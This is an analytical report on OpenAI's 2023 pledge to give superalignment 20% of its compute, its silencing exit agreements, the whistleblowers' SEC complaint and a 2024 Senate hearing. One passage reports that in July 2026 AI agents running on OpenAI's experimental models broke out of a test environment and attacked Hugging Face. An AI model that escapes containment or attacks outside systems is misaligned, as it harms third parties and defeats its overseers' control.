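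The promise looked much bigger when OpenAI made it. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He was right whether the pledge meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or a fifth of all its computing power, because the two amounts were then the same. They began to differ only as the company acquired more.

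### What the Superalignment team received

The most detailed evidence about the team's compute comes from a half-dozen sources who told Fortune that the team never got close to the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised. Kahn (2024) also reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* how OpenAI turned down the team's requests.

OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Executives routinely refused such requests from the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members left when it was disbanded. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. In December 2023, the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one,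 but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that it grew worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI was failing to honor its pledge even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was there to press for it, and the boardroom conflict does not explain the failure.

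The sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Researchers also seldom feel they have enough compute, and some of the sources may have resented the team's end. Still, they gave details that OpenAI could have contradicted, including the names of executives, and the company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike's public complaint about "struggling for compute" supports their account. William Saunders, a former member of the team, also told senators under oath in September 2024 that its leaders had struggled to get resources.

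Kahn's sources did not say what share the team received, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI was behind schedule. The team ended in May 2024, a little over ten months into the 48-month pledge. An even schedule would have delivered about 4 percent of the July 2023 compute by then, so the team could have received far less than 20 percent while OpenAI was still on track.

The team did not know the schedule. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the figure. It might have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. In the worked example, 20 percent of the original 100 units each year would come to 80 units over four years, and either of the other schedules would come to 20. This lack of a plan is a serious failing even if OpenAI later delivers every unit, because researchers cannot plan large experiments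 without knowing whether the compute will arrive next quarter or in three years.

### What OpenAI told the senators

The first question in the five U.S. senators' letter was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". A footnote cites the July 2023 announcement and Kahn's article.

The senators had changed the promise when they paraphrased it. They left out "secured to date", so it sounded like a share of all OpenAI's compute. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with "AI safety", which made the promise easier to meet because much more of the company's work would count.

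The senators asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking if it planned to honour the pledge. They asked for the percentage of compute going to safety research only if it did not. OpenAI answered that it did, so the question did not require it to give a figure.

In the Kwon letter, OpenAI replied that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and not just to one team. Altman made a similar statement on X the next day, in a post reproduced by NDTV. The terms had shifted with each retelling:

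| Statement | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 5 July 2023 | 20 percent of compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| The senators' question, 22 July 2024 | 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | None given |
| The Kwon letter, 31 July 2024 | At least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | A "multi-year period" |
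| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20 percent of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

Kwon kept the limit to compute that OpenAI "had secured", so his sentence was consistent with the original pledge on that point. But the senators had asked about OpenAI's computing resources in general, and he did not tell them that they had misunderstood the size of the promise. Altman's post left out the limit. Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI would keep allocating "20% of its computing resources" to safety-related research. In the worked example, that would be 800 units, while the original pledge was for 20. OpenAI could easily have corrected the mistake but had a clear interest in not doing so.

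### Did the Kwon letter rewrite the pledge?

Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic who found the Kwon letter frustrating, reacted most strongly to this answer, calling it "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI and close to it, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, and he had never heard anyone suggest that other safety work would count. He conceded that he had not found a fully explicit statement from the company or its leaders that the compute was for Superalignment.

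He later corrected part of the charge, writing that OpenAI had promised compute for superintelligence alignment, not specifically for the Superalignment team. He still thought the pledge excluded near-term work by OpenAI's safety systems and preparedness teams, and the work of the post-training team, which refines models after their initial training. He also maintained that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by giving the Superalignment team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would come, even if the literal wording required nothing until 2027.

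With this correction, he concedes part of what Kwon wrote. The pledge was never tied to one team, so OpenAI could close the Superalignment team, move its members elsewhere and still keep the pledge, as long as the research continued and got the promised compute.

OpenAI can also defend part of the wider reading of its pledge. In the 2023 announcement, the company said it could use existing models to study many alignment problems, so an experiment on a current model may well count as research on controlling future ones. Altman and Greg Brockman went further in their May 2024 reply to Leike, where they wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn described this as a shift from theoretical work on later models to testing the models then in development. An executive who believes that companies will learn to align superintelligence by testing each new model could in good faith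 count the compute for those tests towards the pledge.

That defence does not cover everything that Kwon's phrase includes. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping a fraudster and a test for racial bias are each a "safety effort", but OpenAI had said that the new team's work was "in addition to" its work on problems such as misuse and bias. If such work counts, OpenAI could fulfil the pledge with compute it would have used anyway, so the promise added nothing. The word "always" is the hardest part of Kwon's sentence to defend. OpenAI was claiming that it had meant this all along, although its own announcement had described a narrower commitment. It could instead have told the senators that its thinking had changed and that it now wanted to use the compute for a broader set of problems.

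Kwon was right in his letter that the pledge did not belong to one team, and he widened its purpose from alignment research to safety in general. He also did not address the factual complaint. In the passages that critics or reporters have quoted, he did not claim that the Superalignment team had received a fifth of the compute, or that other teams had received it instead.

### What has emerged since 2024

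A lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered the best chance of sworn evidence about the pledge. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a profit-seeking company. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and several former insiders testified.

The judge kept broad arguments about AI risk out of the trial. Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*, reported that she barred Musk's lawyer from telling the jury that AI could kill everyone. The jury had to consider what OpenAI had promised Musk and whether it had betrayed its founding mission, so a 2023 dispute over chip budgets was at most a side issue.

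Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, came closest to the subject. She testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News. They were the AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported her saying that she learned of both closures at the end of 2024, but OpenAI had confirmed the end of the Superalignment team that May, so either she misremembered the date or the site misreported it. OpenAI let the teams' members look for other jobs inside the company. Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, and she told the court that the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

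Her testimony only slightly weakens OpenAI's claim that safety research continued elsewhere, because she told the jury about her own prospects and did not say how much alignment research the company was doing. During cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI required enormous computing power, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it. This exchange helped explain why OpenAI wanted investors, but it did not address how the company divided computing power among its teams.

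Murati's testimony might have settled more, because Kahn's sources had placed her among the executives who refused the team's requests. The court heard her recorded testimony in May. She described Altman as "creating chaos" and said that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Those remarks bear on how far to trust Altman's assurances in general, but not on how many chips the Superalignment team had.

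Tasha McCauley, a former director of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified that the board had not been confident it was properly informed, Courthouse News reported. She was speaking about oversight of the company, not computing power. But the pledge depended on that oversight, because OpenAI had appointed no outside auditor and the board was the obvious body to check whether management was keeping the pledge.

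The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had not sued over the computing pledge, so the verdict does not show that OpenAI kept it.

OpenAI has published some figures about its support for safety research, but they are in dollars, not computing power. On 19 February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The grant supports work outside the company, so it does not show how OpenAI divides its own computing power. In announcing it, OpenAI said that companies like itself were uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing. That is a good reason to fund outsiders who work on other kinds of problem,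 but it also makes the missing figure for computing power more important, since by OpenAI's account few others could do the research the pledge was meant to support.

OpenAI made another promise about resources after July 2026, when AI agents running on its experimental models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The company said it was "investing significantly more" to intervene faster when models misbehaved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This promise is even vaguer than the 2023 pledge, which included a percentage and a deadline. It is also unclear whether the spending would count toward the 2023 pledge, because monitoring today's agents is partly a security task and only partly research into controlling superintelligence.

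### What would count as a breach, and what would settle the matter?

If the pledge lets OpenAI provide a fixed amount of computing power at any time before July 2027, the company can hardly break it early unless it openly abandons the promise or permanently stops work on superintelligence alignment. Until then, it could always say that the compute was still to come, and its growth has made that amount easy to provide near the deadline.

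If OpenAI had to provide the compute on an even schedule, by contrast, it could already be in breach. By December 2026 it should have given alignment research about 17 of the 20 units in the worked example. If the pledge covered a fifth of OpenAI's total compute as that total grew, a single year well below 20 percent would put the company behind, and the gap would become harder to close with each later year.

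The fairest standard lies between the most lenient and most demanding readings of the pledge. The words "secured to date" support a fixed amount of compute, and the reference to many teams means that any group at OpenAI could use it. But the compute should go to superintelligence alignment, as the announcement specified, and arrive early enough to help with a four-year research programme. By that standard, the treatment of the Superalignment team in its first ten months looks like a poor start. It does not prove a breach, because the team's share is unknown and other teams may have used some of the compute for the same problem.

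OpenAI could clear this up with records it probably has. Kahn's sources described quarterly compute budgets, so the company should be able to work out how much each research group received. An auditor would also need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, and whether that included capacity ordered but not yet received. Deciding which projects count as alignment research would be harder, and OpenAI would have to provide a list that outside researchers could dispute.

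OpenAI could reasonably keep its total computing power secret, since rivals would like to know how many chips it had. It had much less reason to keep secret the percentage that had gone to alignment, because an auditor could examine the records in private and report only that figure.

Auditors suited to checking the pledge may already have access to OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 the company announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can question OpenAI's researchers. Their announced tasks cover model behaviour and the quality of safeguards, so checking the compute budget would be a new task, though a small one compared with examining a model for hidden intentions.

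If OpenAI refused, a legal demand might not produce the figures quickly. California sued the company that same month over the Hugging Face attack, and in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested that allegation, and his investigation concerned security incidents, not compute for research. But if he is right, OpenAI resisted even an official who could compel answers, a power the five senators did not have.

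The senators could still improve their question by asking what percentage of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 has gone to superintelligence alignment so far, and which projects have used it.

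## Did the agreements that kept former staff silent come to an end?

The agreements ended for most former employees. On 23 May 2024, two months before the first letter from Congress, OpenAI told them that it would not enforce their promises never to criticise the company or cancel equity they had already earned. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. When the senators later asked whether it would also give up the power to stop critics from selling their equity, it did not say. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to punish the company over its older contracts, but no public action by the regulator is known.

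### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI could pressure departing employees to accept the agreement because of how it paid them. According to Vox, which obtained the exit papers, employees often received most of their expected pay as equity. OpenAI was private, so they could not sell that equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer. The company could therefore threaten to take away a departing employee's equity, or let her keep it but refuse to let her sell it.

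The papers worked like this:

1. OpenAI sent the departing employee a separation letter. If she had vested equity, she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep it. A release of claims gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened.
2. The agreement included the lifelong non-disparagement clause, which applied even to criticism that revealed no secret.
3. She also promised to keep the agreement itself secret. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, wrote that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it", in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced.
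4. In return, OpenAI let her keep her vested equity.
5. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke her promise, she could lose all of it.

Companies often pay departing staff extra for promises like these, but OpenAI offered only what the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

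In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI also gave people only seven days to sign the papers, which left little time to think or find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative said that not signing could affect the employee's equity, and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

Most of the former employees gave in and signed. When one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This threat was harder to object to in public, because the company could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity. But he would have been left with a stake worth a great deal on paper that he might never be able to sell.

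OpenAI had given itself the legal power to carry out both threats. On 10 April 2023, Altman signed the incorporation documents of the company that handled employees' equity. These documents let OpenAI, at its sole discretion, reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who took part in a tender offer.

The secrecy clause protected the other clauses by preventing former employees from warning colleagues about the terms they would face on leaving. It also meant outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or bound by contract. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post written soon after the Vox reports, argued that OpenAI had kept hundreds of former employees from criticising it without most other people, including many current staff, realising it.

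### Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. He refused to sign an agreement to stay silent, putting at risk equity that TIME valued at about $2 million. In an online discussion after he left, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wrote that he "gave up" the equity, so he seems to have believed he had lost it.

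By refusing the exit agreement, he kept the right to criticize OpenAI's behavior, but he gained less freedom than the price suggests. He said he was still bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted when he joined the company, so he could not reveal its secrets to support his criticism.

OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which would include Kokotajlo's. The threat could still do harm, because an employee who has to decide within a week cannot know that the company will never carry it out. Kokotajlo acted assuming it would.

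William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024, three months before the Vox report. He described OpenAI's restrictive non-disparagement agreement under oath at the Senate hearing that September, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses about protecting whistleblowers. He testified that every departing employee was given the agreement and would lose all their equity if they did not sign. He said it required them to "effectively not criticize the company" and to tell nobody they had signed (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

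Saunders's testimony matches the documents on the ban on criticism, the secrecy and the threat to equity. He also said the company gave the agreement to everyone, which a handful of leaked contracts could not establish. He did not tell the senators whether he had signed or how much money he had at stake, so the sum is known only in Kokotajlo's case.

The *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) includes as an attachment the text of "A Right to Warn", an open letter that he and Kokotajlo both signed, but does not describe the agreement. In the letter's first principle, the signatories ask AI companies not to enter into or enforce any ban on criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". A company that blocks the sale of equity hinders that benefit even if it does not cancel the equity. The signatories published the letter twelve days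 after OpenAI's May memo. By then, the company had promised not to cancel equity but had not promised to let everyone sell it.

### Who brought about the change?

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised the next day. In his post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it and that he "did not know this was happening".

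By 22 May Vox had published documents that made Altman's explanation harder to accept. He had signed the incorporation documents that contained the powers over equity, and Kwon had signed a separation letter that made keeping vested equity depend on signing the release. Altman may still have been telling the truth, since he could have signed without reading every clause. But senior managers had signed these documents, so OpenAI could not blame the terms on a junior employee.

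OpenAI sent a memo to former employees on 23 May, six days after the first report on the agreements, and shared it with current staff. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the memo said OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed the agreement. OpenAI also promised not to enforce non-disparagement clauses or non-solicitation clauses, which restrict former employees from recruiting old colleagues. A spokesperson said the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

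Congress cannot have caused any of this, because the five senators did not write to OpenAI until 22 July. The credit belongs to Vox and to the former employees who refused to sign or leaked their contracts. Sayidali and colleagues also attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage.

Kwon gave a different account in a message to staff that was leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the company's own team had caught it about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI found the problem before the press did. But it had not yet released its former employees from the agreement, and that same spring its representatives were still telling departing employees that their equity was at risk. OpenAI might have fixed the contracts quietly later in the year, but the timing strongly suggests that publicity prompted the change.

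The July notice is harder to place. OpenAI told the five senators that it had sent a follow-up message to current and former employees that month and had updated its documents, but no published account gives the day. It had several possible reasons to write again:

- The whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and the Washington Post reported their complaint on 13 July.
- Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 July.
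- The five senators asked about non-disparagement and tender offers on 22 July.

It is unclear whether OpenAI sent its second message, in July, before or after the senators wrote. Lawmakers may therefore have helped prompt that message and the new documents, but there is no proof that they did. The date on the message would largely settle the question. In August, Warren and Trahan asked for copies of both messages.

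### How complete was the release?

OpenAI was releasing "a majority of past employees" from non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people with mutual agreements.

There is a fair argument for leaving mutual agreements in place, because both sides gave something and a former employee may want to hold the company to its promise. But departing staff who can negotiate such a promise are often senior, and senior people tend to know most about how a company makes decisions. A few mutual agreements could therefore keep a good deal of important testimony from the public.

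Some critics doubted that the memo had reached everyone else. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out how few people had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to a trick internet companies use when the law forbids them to reveal secret demands for customer data. A company states on its website that it has never received such a demand, and removes the statement if one arrives. It was similarly hard to tell which former OpenAI employees were still bound by a secrecy clause, because those who were could not say so, and those who were free may simply have kept quiet.

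Those doubts were reasonable in the first weeks and have weakened since. In the Kwon letter, OpenAI told the senators that it had voided the provisions for current and former employees, again except where they were mutual. Saunders then described the once-secret agreement on the Senate record, and no reports have emerged of OpenAI trying to enforce a non-disparagement clause against him or any other former employee.

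OpenAI gave up its ban on criticism, but all former employees still had to protect confidential information. Companies need this duty because a departing engineer could otherwise take their designs to a rival. But a former employee who thinks a safety test went badly may be unable to describe the test without breaking that duty. "A Right to Warn" still objected to broad confidentiality agreements after the May memo, which had not addressed that part of its complaint.

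### Can critics still sell their equity?

The five U.S. senators (2024) asked OpenAI to make a commitment on tender offers or explain why it wouldn't, and it did neither. Kwon's promise that OpenAI would never cancel vested equity means critics can keep their stakes, but it doesn't cover whether they may sell them.

In May, an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Vox that former employees had historically "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This answer was less complete than it sounded, because it did not guarantee that OpenAI would let every former employee sell, or promise that the practice would continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic who went through the Kwon letter, noted that OpenAI had also addressed the inclusion of former employees in its sales internally, but he thought that statement left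 some ambiguity.

The best later evidence is a stock sale in December 2024. Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune that about 400 current and former employees were to sell stock to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, at $210 a share. Many stood to receive millions of dollars. So OpenAI had not shut former employees out as a group, and there is no known report of it turning away a critic.

But the offer was open only to "certain" employees and former staff, and Goldman's source did not explain how the company chose them. OpenAI's valuation had doubled in a year, to $157 billion, so being allowed to sell was worth far more than before. The company could have ended the uncertainty by telling the senators that it would never consider public criticism when deciding who could sell.

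### What did the whistleblowers tell the SEC?

The SEC complaint concerned a narrower and more legal problem than whether former employees could disparage the company in the press. Federal law limits what a company can do to stop them from talking to the regulator.

Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, sets that limit. It prohibits any action that impedes someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. That includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication.

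Rule 21F-17 applies to "any action" by any person, so a company, public or private, can break it through the wording of a contract alone. However, the rule protects only reports about securities law. It does not give an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous the right to tell the SEC so, unless she believes, for instance, that the company misled its investors about the danger.

The whistleblowers alleged four violations in their letter of 1 July 2024 and cited earlier SEC cases for each. The table lists the main cases and the penalties the SEC announced.

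| What OpenAI's agreements allegedly did | How that could impede a report | Earlier cases and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Banned disparagement with no exception for reports to the SEC | The company could treat a report of fraud as disparagement | Brink's, 2022: $400,000 |
| Required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities | The employee would have to reveal her plan to the company she was reporting | KBR, 2015: $130,000; BlueLinx, 2016: $265,000; Guggenheim Securities, 2021: $208,912 |
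| Made employees keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained violations | She could not show the SEC the unlawful clause | J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024: $18 million |
| Made employees give up whistleblower payments | She would take the risk of reporting without the reward that Congress created | BlueLinx, 2016: as above; Health Net, 2016: $340,000; BlackRock, 2017: $340,000 |

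The loss of payments can matter a great deal, because a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Someone who expects reporting to end her career may reasonably ask whether she can afford to do it.

The May memo did not clearly fix most of these problems. It ended OpenAI's enforcement of non-disparagement clauses, which dealt with the first allegation except where an agreement was mutual. It did not mention any duty to ask for consent before going to the authorities or any waiver of payments. The whistleblowers also complained about employment contracts, so some terms could have bound people who had never seen an exit agreement. OpenAI may have dealt with all this in its updated documents in July, but it has not published the copies that lawmakers requested.

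### Would the allegation stand up?

If the contracts contained what the whistleblowers described, the SEC's past enforcement supports their complaint. In its first case under the rule, the agency objected that KBR required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a confidentiality statement, which threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter without permission from the company's lawyers. Although the SEC said it knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from coming forward, it fined KBR. OpenAI's point that it never cancelled anyone's equity would therefore not have been a complete defence.

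Changing the contracts would not have been enough either. KBR had agreed to amend its statement and still paid a penalty. It also agreed to tell employees who had signed the old version that they did not need permission from its general counsel before speaking to a government agency.

OpenAI could not have relied on being a private company as a defense either. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower payments. The same month D. E. Shaw, a private investment firm, agreed to pay $10 million for requiring departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency in order to receive deferred pay and other benefits. That case looks most like OpenAI's, because D. E. Shaw also used money to control what departing employees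 could safely tell the authorities.

The case against OpenAI is weaker because the public has not seen the full set of contracts attached to the complaint. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) calls the agreements illegal, but the firm represents the whistleblowers, and no regulator or court has endorsed its view. A sentence in the contracts that clearly allowed reports to government agencies would have answered much of the complaint. OpenAI's spokespeople pointed to a whistleblower policy that protects such reports, which is some evidence of good intentions but does not show what was in the contracts.

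Even a successful case would probably have cost OpenAI little. Most of the fines in the table are below half a million dollars, and even the $18 million that J.P. Morgan Securities paid would be small for a company worth $157 billion. The greater benefit would have come from an order like KBR's. Everyone affected could have received a plain statement, backed by the SEC, that they were free to talk to the authorities, and the public could have read what was wrong with the contracts.

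The whistleblowers urged the SEC to act even if OpenAI was already reforming, so that other AI companies would take notice and OpenAI would correct every improper agreement it had used. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) quotes their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, calling the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on employees. He also asked what OpenAI was doing to become an organisation that welcomed oversight.

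### Has the SEC acted?

As of December 2026, no SEC order, settlement or lawsuit against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known. The agency has not publicly cleared the company either.

The SEC's silence is hard to interpret because the agency usually does not confirm that an investigation exists and can close one without an announcement. Its staff may never have opened a case, may have decided that OpenAI's changes were enough, or may still be investigating. Gary Gensler, whom the whistleblowers had written to, left the agency in January 2025, and his successors may have had other priorities. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still act over contracts that OpenAI was using in the spring of 2024.

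The agency was still enforcing the rule when the complaint arrived. In September 2024, about two months after the Post's story, it announced settlements with seven public companies over agreements that made employees give up whistleblower payments. Together the companies paid more than $3 million. OpenAI was not among them, but that means little, because two months would have been very fast for a new investigation.

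Grassley had asked OpenAI about SEC investigations, but the company has not answered publicly. It probably had one to report, because the Wall Street Journal wrote in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. That inquiry followed Altman's dismissal and began before the whistleblowers complained, so it would not show that the SEC was investigating the exit agreements.

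Grassley's question about employees who asked to speak to federal authorities also has no known public answer. He later introduced a bill that would protect AI workers who report dangers, even when no securities law is involved.

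## What did the September 2024 Senate hearing establish?

The hearing produced one serious new allegation about OpenAI. William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff, testified under oath that for long periods hundreds of employees could have stolen the company's most advanced AI models. The senators learned less about whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Josh Hawley read out Sam Altman's 2023 assurance about safety testing, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way. Nobody mentioned the three letters of inquiry, the Kwon letter or the 20 percent pledge.

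### Who testified, and who did not

Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing on 17 September 2024, with Hawley as ranking member. Altman had testified before the same subcommittee sixteen months earlier. Blumenthal's office announced the hearing in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. The office said the hearing would explore ways to protect consumers and hear about experts' experience in the industry. The senators were not investigating OpenAI alone, and Blumenthal said during the session that he was not singling out any company.

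Two of the four witnesses had been inside OpenAI:

- Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until the upheaval over Altman's dismissal in November 2023.
- William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024.
- Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had been a researcher at Microsoft and Google. She worked at Hugging Face but testified in a personal capacity.
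- David Evan Harris, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023.

Mitchell and Harris could tell the senators how large technology companies treat their safety staff, but they had no inside knowledge of OpenAI.

Blumenthal had all four witnesses swear to tell the truth. This gave their testimony a legal weight that the Kwon letter probably lacked, because a witness who knowingly lies under oath to a Senate committee risks prosecution for perjury. The oath matters most for what witnesses saw themselves, since a witness who sincerely gives an opinion or repeats a mistaken newspaper story has not committed perjury.

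No one then working at OpenAI testified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official web page for the hearing, lists only the four witnesses and their written statements. The senators therefore could not put Saunders's claims to Altman, or ask Jason Kwon about the reply he had signed seven weeks earlier. Jan Leike, whose resignation did much to start the affair, was also absent. It is not known whether the subcommittee invited any of them.

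None of the eight lawmakers who had written to OpenAI asked questions either. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, names the seven senators who did: Blumenthal, Hawley, Dick Durbin, John Kennedy, Amy Klobuchar, Alex Padilla and Marsha Blackburn. This helps explain why the hearing did not follow up on the letters.

### What Saunders knew at first hand

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI claimed to take security seriously but had not made it a priority. While he worked there, he said, "there were long periods of time" when weaknesses in its systems would have let him or hundreds of others get past the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders wrote "engineers" in the written version, but the word in Hendrix's transcript is "employees", which could include non-technical staff.

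His sworn testimony as a former employee is more specific than anything OpenAI is known to have told the five senators about security. It indicated that employees' concerns about cybersecurity would have been justified, but he did not say whether he had reported the weaknesses to anyone, so the senators' question about such concerns remained partly unanswered.

He described an opportunity for theft but did not claim that anyone had used it, and he gave no dates. GPT-4 already existed in 2022, when Microsoft tested it in India, so at least one of the vulnerable periods must have fallen between then and his departure in February 2024. That period might have ended before OpenAI made its White House commitment on model weights, and the commitment did not cover GPT-4 anyway. His testimony is therefore good evidence of weak security but does not prove that OpenAI broke the commitment.

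None of the senators asked when the weaknesses began, who at OpenAI knew about them, or whether the company had fixed them before Saunders left. Those questions would have made the allegation much more useful. Just before Blackburn's turn, Saunders explained that a company must secure its models before it knows how dangerous they are. Blackburn began with "to the point you were just making" but moved on to online privacy and Meta's use of British users' posts.

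When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders gave a reason for the poor security. He said that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow researchers down or give them extra work. His explanation is plausible, and he had done that research himself. It also suggests the problem would tend to recur, because every new safeguard would meet the same objection.

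In the same answer, he said OpenAI often told customers that it would ship a product by a certain date, and only then worked out how much safety testing it could fit in. He named no product, and he had left three months before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, so he could not have seen that launch from the inside. He was describing an earlier period, but the pattern was the same one that employees had reported to the Washington Post.

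His evidence about the Superalignment team's struggle for resources was weaker. He had been on the team and could have seen the struggle himself, but he left before its leaders did, so his account of why they left relied partly on others. He did not say which resources the team lacked, such as compute or staff, or how much it lacked. His statement may also not be fully independent of what Kahn's anonymous sources had told Fortune, because Saunders could have been one of them.

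He also described OpenAI's exit agreement, which he had come across when he resigned.

### What Toner took from public reports

As a director, Toner had seen more of OpenAI's leadership than Saunders had, but she was less free to talk about it. She told Hawley that she would answer as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and Blumenthal acknowledged limits on what she could discuss publicly.

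In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", but she named no incident at OpenAI. When Blumenthal quoted the line and asked what she had in mind, she replied that there had "now been enough public reporting" to illustrate it and gave two examples.

The first was Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, already reported in the press and in Warren and Trahan's letter. Toner, who was an OpenAI director at the time of the test, said that it had reached tens of thousands of users, and that the deployment safety board Microsoft had bypassed was meant to coordinate safety between the two companies. Her decision to repeat the example under oath makes it more credible, because she could have chosen another if she had known it to be false.

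Hawley then asked her to elaborate on her public statement earlier that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said that one of the processes she had in mind was the deployment safety board, and she mentioned Microsoft's breach again. This was the most serious accusation anyone made against Altman that day, but she did not say what he had told the directors or how it differed from the truth, and Hawley did not press her.

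The India test is also stronger evidence about Microsoft than about OpenAI, because Microsoft ignored the safety board, which Toner called a great idea. The test does show that OpenAI had a safety process that its most important partner could bypass.

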